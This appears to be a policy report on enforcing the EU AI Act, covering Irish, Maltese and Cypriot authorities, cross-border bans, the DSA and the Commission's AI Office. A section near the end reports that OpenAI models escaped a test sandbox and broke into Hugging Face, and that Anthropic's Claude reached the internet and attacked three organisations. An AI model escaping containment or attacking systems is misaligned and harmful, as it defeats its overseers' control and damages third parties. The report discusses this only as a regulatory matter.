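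For almost a year, Ireland had market surveillance authorities that lacked the powers to enforce the AI Act. The government named the first nine four days before the deadline. *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, explains that they still needed national legislation to supervise companies and enforce the Act. The government published the bill in June 2026, the president signed it on 21 July, and it came into operation on 31 July, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026). Until then, the Act's provisions on penalties applied in Ireland, but Irish authorities did not have the national powers to use them.

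Ireland met the deadline for naming authorities and Germany missed it by almost a year, but the laws giving those authorities their powers took effect two days apart, Germany's on 29 July 2026 and Ireland's on 31 July. Other countries were further behind. Of the 19 that Cullen International surveyed in April, seven had neither a national AI law nor a proposal for one.

A missing enforcement law mainly hurts people in the country that lacks it, because other states can still act on their own markets. It can also obstruct other states' investigations. For example, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur needs Malta's help to search a Maltese company's office, so if Maltese inspectors had no power to enter, neither country could search it.

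### Ireland's fifteen authorities

Ireland divided enforcement of the Act among existing regulators. Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a digest for members of the Irish parliament, list 15 of them. The Central Bank supervises AI in financial firms, and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises AI for policing and border control. The others include the regulators of medicines, railways, broadcasting and workplace relations.

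The new law also created the AI Office of Ireland, which is separate from the Commission's AI Office. It coordinates the 15 authorities, gives them access to technical and legal experts and supports their joint investigations, but does not investigate companies itself. It has replaced the enterprise minister as Ireland's contact point. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the body that regulates Irish doctors, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

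The Irish office had only a skeleton staff while the government was preparing the bill, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'*. It can hire more people only if the enterprise minister approves and the minister for public expenditure consents. CySEC similarly had to negotiate staffing with Cyprus's finance ministry, and its staff shortage lasted for years.

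Ireland has a better record of funding its data protection regulator, the DPC. The DPC's staff grew from 213 in early 2024 to 251 (Euronews, 2025) and reached 295 in 2025. But its caseload also grew, even before its AI work began.

An Irish parliamentary committee recommended in December 2025 that the office have enough independence, money and technical experts to avoid conflicts of interest with the state's own use of AI, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*. Ireland's human rights commission warned legislators in May 2026 that the planned oversight was not independent enough (IHREC, *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*).

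The law makes the office independent in its work, but lets the enterprise minister direct it to follow government policy on AI. The minister cannot use this power to influence fines, the coordination of authorities or their access to experts, so it applies mainly to the office's work on innovation and public awareness.

The minister can also make the rules for Ireland's regulatory sandbox, including who gets in, and authorities in other countries have to take its reports into account. A government that wanted to attract AI companies would therefore find it easier to influence the sandbox than an investigation. But the enterprise minister was also one of the 15 authorities, so he had investigations of his own to oversee.

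### How Ireland would fine an AI company

The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) allows Irish inspectors to prohibit a system, seize unsafe products, demand the removal of online content and order a company to correct a breach. A provider that refuses to give them documents, data or source code commits a criminal offence punishable by up to six months in prison.

In most cases an independent adjudicator decides on fines. The AI Office of Ireland nominates adjudicators, and the minister has to appoint them unless they lack the qualifications or independence for the job. The Central Bank and the consumer protection authority use their own procedures.

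The company then has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not appeal, the authority must still ask the court to confirm the fine, and the company owes nothing until the court does. The same requirement is one reason billions of euros in DPC fines remain unpaid.

Ireland has tried to shorten the disputes this time. The High Court must decide appeals as promptly as possible, and can annul a decision only for a serious error or unfair procedure. A company can appeal further only if the High Court finds that the case raises a legal question of exceptional public importance. The DPC's cases against LinkedIn and others have stalled partly over how closely a judge may review a decision, so settling that question in advance should help. But a company still does not have to pay a fine while it appeals, and no company has yet tested the new rules.

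In November 2026, music industry witnesses told a parliamentary committee that other countries see Ireland as "light touch" on AI because it relies on technology companies (The Irish Times, *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation*, 2026). One member of parliament called the remarks "fairly charged". The Irish authorities had held their AI powers for less than four months, which is too short a time to judge them, so the reputation more likely comes from data protection.

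### Malta and Cyprus

Malta's main AI authority, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, leads on market surveillance, serves as the contact point and approves certifiers. Malta's data protection commissioner also does some of the market surveillance. The tracker placed Malta in the top group in June, despite Malta's blank entry in the Commission's list.

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority has more experience with AI than most of its counterparts. Malta founded it in 2018 to certify blockchain systems and promote the industry. In 2019 the government announced a voluntary certification programme for AI, which it described as the world's first national one.

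The authority's staff should have learned to read technical documentation by assessing systems for certification. But enforcement will involve companies that don't want to cooperate, unlike developers that apply for a certificate. The authority also originally had the job of promoting the companies it will now police, much as Malta's gambling regulator licensed an industry that the government considered essential.

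Cyprus gave all its AI Act roles to one official, the Commissioner of Communications. This suits a small state because it keeps the few available specialists together, and foreign authorities know whom to call. But the commissioner's staff will have to understand medical devices, hiring software and school admissions, whereas Ireland can assign each to a different regulator.

The tracker lists no financial supervisor among Cyprus's AI authorities, although the AI Act makes such supervisors responsible by default for high-risk systems at banks and insurers. Financial firms can use passporting rights to serve customers abroad, so it could matter well beyond Cyprus whether CySEC, the central bank or the commissioner supervises these systems.

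### Are small states further behind?

Small states have named their authorities faster than large ones. In June 2026, the tracker's top group included eight of the 15 member states with fewer than 10 million people, but only one of the 12 larger states, Italy. Those nine states have about a fifth of the EU's population, most of it in Italy.

| State | Population | AI authorities | Tracker rating, June 2026 |
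|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.5 million | 15 existing bodies, with a coordinating office since July 2026 | Clear |
| Malta | 0.6 million | Malta Digital Innovation Authority and the data protection commissioner | Clear |
| Cyprus | 1 million | Commissioner of Communications | Clear |
| Germany | 84 million | Bundesnetzagentur for most systems, since July 2026 | Partly clear |
| Austria | 9 million | None appointed | Unclear |

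Lack of money does not explain the delays. Austria and Belgium had named no authority, while the poorer Lithuania and Hungary had. Austria had started early. A 2023 government plan indicated that an AI service desk at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator would become the country's market surveillance authority. The desk opened, but by June 2026 it still had no enforcement role.

The legal route probably explains more. Hungary named its authorities by government decree and Ireland by ministerial regulation. Germany's bill had to pass both chambers of parliament. By June 2026, Poland's bill, which creates a new commission, had passed only the lower house. The Netherlands had published a draft law in April that divides the work among ten authorities. Large states also tend to have more regulators that want a share of the work, though Finland, with fewer than 6 million people, has many too.

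A small state that hopes to attract AI companies also has a reason to look ready to enforce the Act. Ireland's junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, welcomed the new law as strengthening the country's position as a "digital regulatory hub". Naming an authority quickly is therefore some evidence that a small state can set up supervision, but not that it intends to be strict.

### How many people the work takes

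The AI Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. It does not set a required number of staff.

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that each member state would need between one and 25 extra full-time staff, depending on the capacity of its existing authorities. The upper figure now looks low for some states, since ESMA later told CySEC alone to add 30 to 40 people to supervise brokers. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after the Commission made its estimate, but those rules created work mostly for the Commission itself. Its AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit in autumn 2026, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The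 EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Enforcing the Act costs a small state more per resident because some of the cost is fixed. Suppose an authority hires one specialist in each of the seven subjects, at an invented cost of €100,000 a year each. The total of €700,000 comes to about €1.20 per resident in Malta and less than one cent in Germany. If each of Ireland's 15 authorities hired its own seven specialists, the country would need 105, at about €1.90 per resident. If the 15 shared one team, the cost would be about 13 cents. In practice one person can cover several subjects, but the comparison shows why Ireland set up a central office.

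The number of AI systems to check does not shrink in proportion to a country's population. An employer in Malta can buy much the same hiring programs as an employer in Germany, and the Maltese authority is responsible for all those on its market. It can reasonably save effort by relying on larger authorities' findings, provided those authorities are carrying out checks.

These problems affect other countries less than CySEC's staff shortage did, because those countries can investigate Cypriot hiring software themselves. Understaffing in a small state matters abroad mainly when the state's decisions also apply in other countries, especially its decisions to approve certifiers.

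ESMA's reviewers exposed CySEC's weakness by comparing its staff numbers with the number of firms it supervised. A similar ratio for AI authorities would mean little yet, because the main duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and nobody knows how many providers each country will have. The tracker does not cover staff or budgets, so a state can be in its top group even if only one official is working on enforcement.

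Every two years, member states must report to the Commission on whether their authorities have adequate funding and staff. The first reports were due in August 2025, when many states had no authority to report on. The next are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules take effect for systems such as hiring software, which leaves little time to recruit if the reports show a shortage. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where member states can discuss them and recommend improvements, but the AI Act does not require anyone to publish them.

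### Borrowing experts

A small authority can use specialists it does not employ. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel mainly advises on general-purpose models, but national authorities can also ask its members for help with their own cases. States may have to pay a fee for this, which the Commission has to set at a level every member state can afford. A state that needs a speech recognition expert for three weeks a year would pay much less this way than by hiring one.

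The Commission must also designate one or more EU testing facilities, which can examine AI systems and give authorities technical advice. One good facility could serve all 27 countries, because a hiring program discriminates in the same way whether it is tested in Malta or Germany.

If a type of high-risk system poses a serious risk in two or more countries, their authorities can also propose a joint investigation with the Commission, which the AI Office helps to coordinate. Ireland's new law explicitly gives its inspectors the power to assist the Commission in these cases. It also lets the AI Office of Ireland sign cooperation agreements with similar bodies abroad, so Ireland could, for example, share a team of specialists with Malta.

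In the American bank study by Agarwal and colleagues, examiners' training and experience mattered more than their number, so a small authority may benefit more from access to a few very good specialists than from a larger number of generalists.

Outside experts can tell an authority whether a program discriminates, but the authority needs its own lawyers and inspectors to open a case, order a company to correct the program or defend a fine in court. It also needs staff who read complaints closely enough to notice which ones deserve a test. The six states that had named no authority by June 2026 had nobody who could request the experts' help.

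## Which safeguards let other countries act when one authority does not?

If Malta's authority never examines a Maltese AI hiring program, Germany can ban the program in Germany, and the AI Act has a procedure that can extend the ban to all 27 member states. The procedure starts only when an authority decides to act. The AI Act has few of the tools that data protection and financial law provide for putting pressure on an authority that does nothing.

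### From a national ban to a European one

According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority that evaluates a dangerous AI system and finds that it breaches the Act gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the breach extends beyond its territory, the authority also tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and ordered.

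When an authority provisionally restricts or bans a system because the company has not complied, it notifies the other authorities. The notification identifies the system, describes the breach and the risk, and includes the company's arguments. The remaining deadlines depend on the kind of breach.

| Step | Most breaches | Banned practices |
|---|---|---|
| Other authorities or the Commission may object | Three months from the notification | 30 days from the notification |
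| The Commission decides, if there is a dispute | Six months from the notification | 60 days from the notification |

The Commission's time to decide runs from the notification, not from the objection, so an objection on the last day leaves it only half that time. In an ordinary dispute, about seven months could pass between Germany's order to the company and the Commission's decision. A case about a banned practice would take less than three months. However, the Act sets no time limit for the initial evaluation, and other countries only have to follow a justified ban "without undue delay".

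If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and every other authority, even one that never read the notification, must take appropriate measures on its own market. Under the GDPR, authorities that do not object in time have to accept the lead authority's draft decision, however mild it is.

If Malta objected, the Commission would consult the authority concerned and the company, then decide alone whether the ban was justified, according to the European Commission's *Article 81* page. All member states would have to restrict the program if the Commission found the ban justified; otherwise Germany would have to withdraw it. The home state can therefore delay a European ban by a few months but cannot veto it, and the procedure does not suspend the German ban in the meantime. The Act has no provision for the Commission missing its deadline.

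The same procedure can correct a provider that wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, the authority sets a deadline for compliance, to which the 15-day maximum does not apply. If the provider ignores the deadline, the authority bans the system nationally and notifies the other countries. One authority can therefore end a false classification across the EU. For lifts, medical devices and similar products, existing product-law procedures apply instead if they give equivalent protection.

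The AI Act's main duties have not yet started to apply, so a case from product law is a better guide to how these safeguards work. The EU's radio equipment directive has a notification procedure similar to the AI Act's, also with three months for objections. In September 2023 France's radio frequency agency ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12, which was on sale across the EU. The agency's own measurements had shown that the phone exceeded the EU limit for radiation absorbed by the hand or leg. Apple disputed the test but released a software update for French users that autumn.

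### Help from other authorities

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur may need evidence that only Malta can force a company to hand over. The European Commission's *Article 74* page confirms that the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, applies to AI systems. Under that regulation, an authority that has tried and failed to get information can send a reasoned request to the authority in a country that can compel its disclosure. The other authority then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The Bundesnetzagentur could also ask Malta to take enforcement measures, which Malta should do without delay, though the regulation sets no fixed deadline.

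Malta may refuse either kind of request by showing that complying would substantially impair its own work. An understaffed authority can make that argument more easily than a well-staffed one, so the duty to comply is weakest where other countries are most likely to need it. The Cypriot financial regulator's late replies to its counterparts show how much a staff shortage can delay a foreign investigation.

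Regulation 2019/1020 helps more once an authority has finished a case. Other countries can use its evidence without further formalities. They must also presume that a product it found unlawful is unlawful, unless one of them has investigated and concluded otherwise. A small authority could rely on German tests of a hiring program instead of paying for its own.

Legal scholars Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou call the AI Act's rules on cooperation "rather vague", particularly about how authorities should exchange information (*Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, 2025). When they wrote, no national court had asked the Court of Justice to interpret Regulation 2019/1020. They point instead to the general duty of EU authorities to cooperate in good faith, which the Court applied in a 2023 case involving Meta.

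In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority had restricted how Facebook combined its users' data with data from other websites. The EU Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider whether a company complies with the GDPR, but must first consult the data protection authority responsible. If the data protection authority does not reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue, so one regulator's silence does not block another that has its own legal basis to act.

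Authorities can also investigate some high-risk systems together, but the Act sets no timetable for this, and an unwilling authority can stay out. The AI Board can support a joint investigation only with the agreement of the authorities involved, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66*.

### Complaints

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants do not appear to need to show any harm or personal interest. A campaign group could therefore complain about the same program in ten countries at once.

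This tactic should work better under the AI Act than under the GDPR. In June 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained in 11 countries about Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts. Meta paused the plan within days at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still the lead authority. The other authorities could not simply have taken over the case. Under the AI Act, any of the ten authorities could investigate the program itself, so one strict authority would be enough.

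However, none of the ten would have to open a case. Authorities handle complaints under their own procedures, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page. The GDPR lets complainants sue an authority that does not deal with their complaint or does not tell them about its progress within three months. The AI Act has no such deadline, so a complainant would have to rely on whatever remedies national law offers against an inactive public body.

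### Asking the AI Office to act

Since July 2026, national authorities have been able to ask the AI Office to intervene over systems that only the Office supervises, such as an AI laboratory's own chatbot. Under the new Article 75(2a), an authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. Its request must name the company, describe the facts and state which provisions the company allegedly infringed.

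The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. If it proceeds, the European Union's amendments require it to report major developments and the outcome to the country that asked. That country can also help, since the Office may appoint national investigators or ask an authority to inspect a company on its behalf.

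The four-month deadline covers only the decision whether to act, and the investigation that follows has no deadline. Italy's data protection authority took ten days to act against ChatGPT in 2023. Under the AI Act, an Italian AI authority would have no such emergency power over the chatbot and might wait four months for an answer to its request.

The request must also go through the country's single point of contact. A government that has not named one therefore has no clear way to use the procedure, even if one of its regulators has found a problem.

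A second provision, Article 75a(2), lets an authority that merely has "reason to suspect" a breach ask the AI Office to assess the matter, but it does not mention the four-month deadline. An authority with strong evidence should therefore cite Article 75(2a), which requires the Office to answer.

The amendments give an authority no right of appeal if the AI Office refuses its request to act. Member states can challenge Commission decisions before the Court of Justice, but it is unclear whether such a refusal would count as a decision. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches, fines and binding commitments, but not its replies to these requests, so the public might never learn that a country had asked it to act.

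### What other laws provide

The table compares these powers with safeguards under other EU laws.

| Safeguard | Time limit | Equivalent under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR urgency procedure | A national ban lasts up to three months; the EDPB decides within two weeks of an urgent request | National bans for most systems, with no three-month limit; none for systems under the AI Office |
| Binding decisions by the EDPB | One month, or up to two and a half in difficult cases | A Commission decision, but only on a national ban already in place |
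| Deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases | 12 or 15 months for a draft decision, plus up to 12 more in complex cases | None for the investigation |
| Peer review in finance | Two months to say whether the authority will comply with a recommendation | Voluntary reviews |
| Breach-of-law procedure in finance | Two months for a recommendation, then one month to comply | None |
| Infringement proceedings | Usually two months to answer each Commission letter, none overall | The same procedure |
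| Private lawsuits | Set by national law | Available only through other laws |

Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, made the best-known use of the urgency procedure. In July 2023 its data protection authority banned Meta from using Norwegians' online behaviour to target advertising without valid consent and imposed a fine of one million kroner (about €90,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. Because the ban could last only three months, the authority asked the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. In October the EDPB told Ireland to ban the practice across the European Economic Area within two weeks. Meta introduced a paid version without advertising soon afterwards. Hamburg's authority had used the same procedure against WhatsApp in 2021 but failed to convince the EDPB.

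Norway needed the EDPB because only Ireland, as the lead authority, could issue a permanent ban. The EDPB raised WhatsApp's fine through the ordinary dispute procedure, but neither that procedure nor the urgency procedure helps much if the lead authority takes years to propose a decision.

The EU adopted a regulation in 2025 to deal with that delay, and it applies from April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send its counterparts a draft decision, with an extension of up to 12 months in complex cases and a shorter limit of 12 months in simple ones. It will also have to share a summary of the main issues early on, so that other authorities can object to the scope of an investigation before it is finished. This could prevent a repeat of the WhatsApp case, in which the EDPB could not rule on a German objection because the file lacked the necessary evidence.

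The deadlines will not speed up every case. The DPC took two years to draft its WhatsApp decision, so it would have met the extended limit of 27 months. Most of the delay came later, in court, and the 2025 regulation does not shorten appeals. The AI Act sets no deadline for national investigations, so a slow authority breaks no rule, but it cannot hold up authorities in other countries.

Financial supervisors have to undergo peer reviews, and ESMA's review of the Cypriot regulator led to more staff and faster replies. Regulation 2019/1020 also provides for peer reviews of market surveillance authorities, but only for those that volunteer, and a weak AI authority is among the least likely to do so.

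EU financial law also has a procedure against a national supervisor that fails to apply the rules. In 2018 the European Banking Authority (EBA) found that Malta's anti-money-laundering unit had breached EU law in its supervision of Pilatus Bank, whose chairman had been arrested in the United States. The EBA issued recommendations, and the Commission followed with a formal opinion that November.

In 2019 EBA staff proposed a similar finding against the Danish and Estonian supervisors over Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion of largely suspicious payments. The EBA's board, made up of the heads of national supervisors, rejected it. A procedure that depends on supervisors condemning one another may therefore fail, but the EU has no such procedure for AI authorities. To get a formal finding against one, an EU body would have to sue its government.

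### Suing the government or the company

The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against a member state that breaks EU law, and it lists failure to name an AI authority by the August 2025 deadline as a possible reason. If the state then ignores a Court of Justice judgment, the Commission can ask the Court to fine it.

Infringement proceedings work best when the breach is visible in a country's laws. The EU Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2010, Austria in 2012 and Hungary in 2014 for failing to protect the independence of their data protection authorities. It would be harder to prove that an authority with a proper legal basis opens too few cases. In 2021, the European Parliament wanted proceedings against Ireland over weak GDPR enforcement, but the Commission did not take the country to court over its data protection authority's record.

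Private lawsuits bypass the regulator. Foreign players, for example, have used them to reclaim losses from Malta's gambling companies. Ho-Dac, a French law professor, explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (2024) that the Act provides only for enforcement by public authorities and leaves private claims to other laws. The Commission proposed a directive to make claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025.

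Two other laws offer some protection. The new Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, and lets people claim for injury, damaged property or lost data. Since July 2026, EU law has also let consumer organisations enforce the AI Act through collective lawsuits, including in other member states. A group of borrowers might benefit from such a lawsuit. A rejected job applicant probably could not use either law, because she is not a consumer and has suffered no injury or property damage, so she would have to rely on national discrimination law.

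### Waiting for another authority

Article 79 obliges an authority to evaluate an AI system only if it has "sufficient reason" to consider the system a risk, and the authority itself judges whether it does. But bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can ask their country's market surveillance authority for documents, which the authority must obtain from the company if necessary. If the documents do not settle the matter, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of a high-risk system, and it must do so within a reasonable time. These requests can force an idle authority to examine a system, but not to punish anyone.

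The AI Board cannot step in when a national authority fails to act. Marcelin reports that researchers see its role as limited to advice and coordination, whereas the EDPB can overrule an authority. *Article 65* gives the Board a standing group where market surveillance authorities can exchange information, which may still be useful. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that national agencies apply EU rules more uniformly when they work closely with EU bodies. But an official who ignores colleagues' advice in this group faces no legal consequences.

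The Commission cannot start a case about an ordinary hiring program. It can decide under Article 81 only after one of the 27 national authorities has banned the program.

Each authority may wait for another to investigate. When France acted against the iPhone 12, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur said it would examine the phone for the German market once the French procedure was far enough advanced. That was a sensible use of German staff, but nobody would have been protected if France had also waited.

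Authorities would have more reason to investigate first if they could recover their costs from the company. Regulation 2019/1020 lets member states authorise this when a company has broken the rules. Suppose a program causes €100 million of harm a year, spread evenly over the EU's population, and a €1 million investigation has a 60% chance of proving a breach and ending the harm. If the authority cannot recover its costs, investigating benefits its country on average only if the country has more than 1.7% of the EU's population, or about 7.5 million people. If it can bill the company whenever it wins, its average cost falls to €400,000 and the threshold to about 3 million people. Ireland, with 5.5 million people, would then have reason to act, but Malta and Cyprus still would not.

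### Too many cases instead of too few

Companies worry more about overlapping regulation than about an authority failing to act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act, partly because of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU regulations. They complained mostly about the rules themselves, but 27 authorities each interpreting those rules could add to the overlap.

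The AI Act reduces the risk that one authority fails to act, without giving any single authority control. Authorities must tell one another about breaches that cross borders, and the Commission can settle disputes over national bans. Authorities setting fines must consider those that other countries have already imposed for the same infringement. Until the Commission decides a dispute, a program can be illegal in Germany and on sale in Austria. This is a burden for the company, but for people in Austria it may still be better than waiting for a lead authority in a country that never acts.

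EU law also limits double punishment. Italy fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over its manipulated emissions tests, and Germany fined the company €1 billion in 2018. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that if the Italian fine was criminal in nature, it could not stand once the German fine had become final, unless the authorities had coordinated closely enough.

A company could try to exploit the rule against double punishment by quickly accepting a small fine in a friendly country, so that it became final before a stricter authority finished its case. But the rule applies only to the same facts. In a 2022 case about sugar producers, the EU Court of Justice let a second country punish effects on its own market if the first had not already done so. A Maltese fine for harm to applicants in Malta should therefore leave Germany free to fine the company for harm to applicants in Germany. If the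 Maltese decision also covered the German applicants, the company would have a better argument against a second fine, but Germany could still ban the program.

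## Would enforcement by the Commission work better?

If the European Commission enforced the whole AI Act, a company could not choose its authority or face several at once. The Commission already has this role for general-purpose models and for most products that laboratories build on their own models, but it has not yet decided a case. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is a better guide, because the Commission has supervised the largest platforms under it since 2023. The DSA cases it has finished moved faster than Ireland's big data protection cases, but the fines have become an issue in trade disputes with the United States.

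### How the Commission came to supervise platforms

The Commission's 2020 proposal for the DSA made the authority in a platform's home state the lead enforcer and let the Commission intervene if that authority failed. By then, large data protection cases had been piling up in Dublin for more than two years. France wanted more power for the countries where users live, while Ireland and several other governments defended the home state's role. The compromise put the Commission in charge of very large platforms and search engines, partly to avoid another backlog in Ireland.

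Home states still supervise smaller platforms, and they share with the Commission the supervision of the largest platforms' ordinary duties, such as letting users report illegal content. In May 2026, for example, Ireland's media regulator opened investigations into Facebook and Instagram over how easily users can change what the two services recommend. Only the Commission enforces the largest services' extra duties. These start with an assessment of the "systemic risks" that a service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

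The European Commission's list of the services it supervised in July 2026 has 25 entries, 16 of them for services based in Ireland. Under the 2020 proposal, the Irish regulator would have had the lead on all 16.

### Cases, delays and fines

By 24 July 2026 the Commission had opened 15 formal proceedings covering 12 services. Three had led to fines, totalling €870 million.

| Company | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Time from opening to fine |
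|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |

The DPC's WhatsApp case took almost three years to reach a fine, and its LinkedIn case took six. However, the table includes only finished cases, and some unfinished ones are slower. The Commission opened an investigation of Meta in April 2024 but did not publish its preliminary view on scam advertisements until 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before the Commission decides. Peers noted in February 2026 that the Commission had not reached even a preliminary finding on X's handling of illegal content, more than two years after opening that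 case.

A fine does not end a breach either. Temu had until 28 August to propose remedies, and the Commission accepted its plan in late October (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Temu has four months from then to produce an interim assessment, by which time the case will be more than two years old.

The Commission moved much faster when it threatened to suspend a product. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August the Commission accepted a binding promise from the company not to bring them back.

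Companies fight the Commission in court as they fight the DPC. X is contesting its fine, and Amazon and Zalando have appealed after failing to overturn their designation as very large platforms. Meta and TikTok persuaded the General Court to annul the fees the Commission charged them for supervision in 2023, though the Commission has appealed. But a challenge in the EU courts does not suspend a Commission decision unless a judge orders it, whereas the DPC cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending. A judge let Amazon delay publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice reversed that order.

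### Pressure from Washington

The Commission took 17 months to fine X after issuing preliminary findings against it. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the decision would probably wait until the EU's trade talks with the United States became clearer. Elon Musk, X's owner, had worked in the Trump administration until that May. After the fine, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

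The dispute grew in July 2026, when American lawmakers asked President Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump announced an investigation the next day and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). He also threatened high tariffs.

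It is hard to tell how much this pressure has affected the Commission. Chinese-owned marketplaces account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines, which might suggest caution towards American companies. But the cases against Temu and AliExpress concerned illegal goods, which are easier to document than failures in content moderation. The Commission also issued its December findings against Meta more than four months after the tariff threat.

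National enforcement would not necessarily be safer from retaliation. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine because of France's tax on digital services (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, Yicai). If a small state's regulator fined an American AI laboratory, the United States could threaten a similar tariff on that state's main export. Tariffs on the whole EU would spread the cost, although a trade specialist told Yicai that exporters with no connection to technology could end up paying it.

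### What the AI Office can do, and with how many people

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the July amendments gave its AI Office further powers over the AI systems the Office supervises. The Office can request information from a company informally or by formal decision. The company may decline an informal request but must not mislead the Office, and it can be fined for disobeying a formal decision.

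When the Office inspects a company's premises, it can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. If the Office finds a breach, it can charge the company the full cost of its work. The new inspection powers apply to AI systems, so in a case that concerns only a model, the Commission must rely on documents and its own tests.

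The Commission has few people to do those tests. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while Ireland's DPC had 295 staff in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because the unit is only part of the AI Office, but national authorities cannot evaluate models for the Commission.

The amended Act promises the Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so EU budget negotiators still decide how much it gets. Under the preamble, which is not binding, the Office should have enough permanent staff to finish work "within reasonable timeframes". Funding under the DSA is more reliable because the largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for their own supervision. The AI Act has no such fee.

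Enforcing the whole Act centrally would take many times the number of people who now evaluate models. In 2021 the Commission estimated that each member state would need one to 25 extra staff, which comes to at most 675 across the EU. One central authority would need fewer, because it would not have to examine the same hiring program 27 times.

### The first cases: OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. The models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

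OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

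Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the answers. If it does open cases, it will have taken five or six months from OpenAI's disclosure, including about two months between the start of its powers and its October requests.

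Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and both incidents happened during tests. But it also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Officials could therefore argue that a laboratory with such a model already on the market must also control the risks of its internal testing. That argument would be harder to make if the model that escaped was unreleased and had no version on sale.

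A central enforcer has a clear advantage in a dispute like this because one body decides what the exemption means, and the EU courts can correct it. The 27 national authorities might have reached different answers, and few would have had anyone able to examine how the models escaped. But if the Commission decides that the exemption applies, or finds it convenient to wait, no national authority can test the question by opening its own case against the models.

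### The arguments for and against

The legislators who extended the AI Office's powers in July gave "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" as their reasons, along with the reach of the systems involved. Supporters of central enforcement also value expertise and freedom from local interests. One team can gather specialists that Malta and Germany would otherwise both have to find, and the Commission gains no tax revenue or jobs from a laboratory's office in Dublin.

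The incentive argument supports enforcement by the Commission where harm is widely spread, because a body that counts all the harm would take on cases in which even Germany's share is too small to prompt national action. The argument is much weaker for a program sold only in Germany, where the national authorities will also find it easier to question the people affected.

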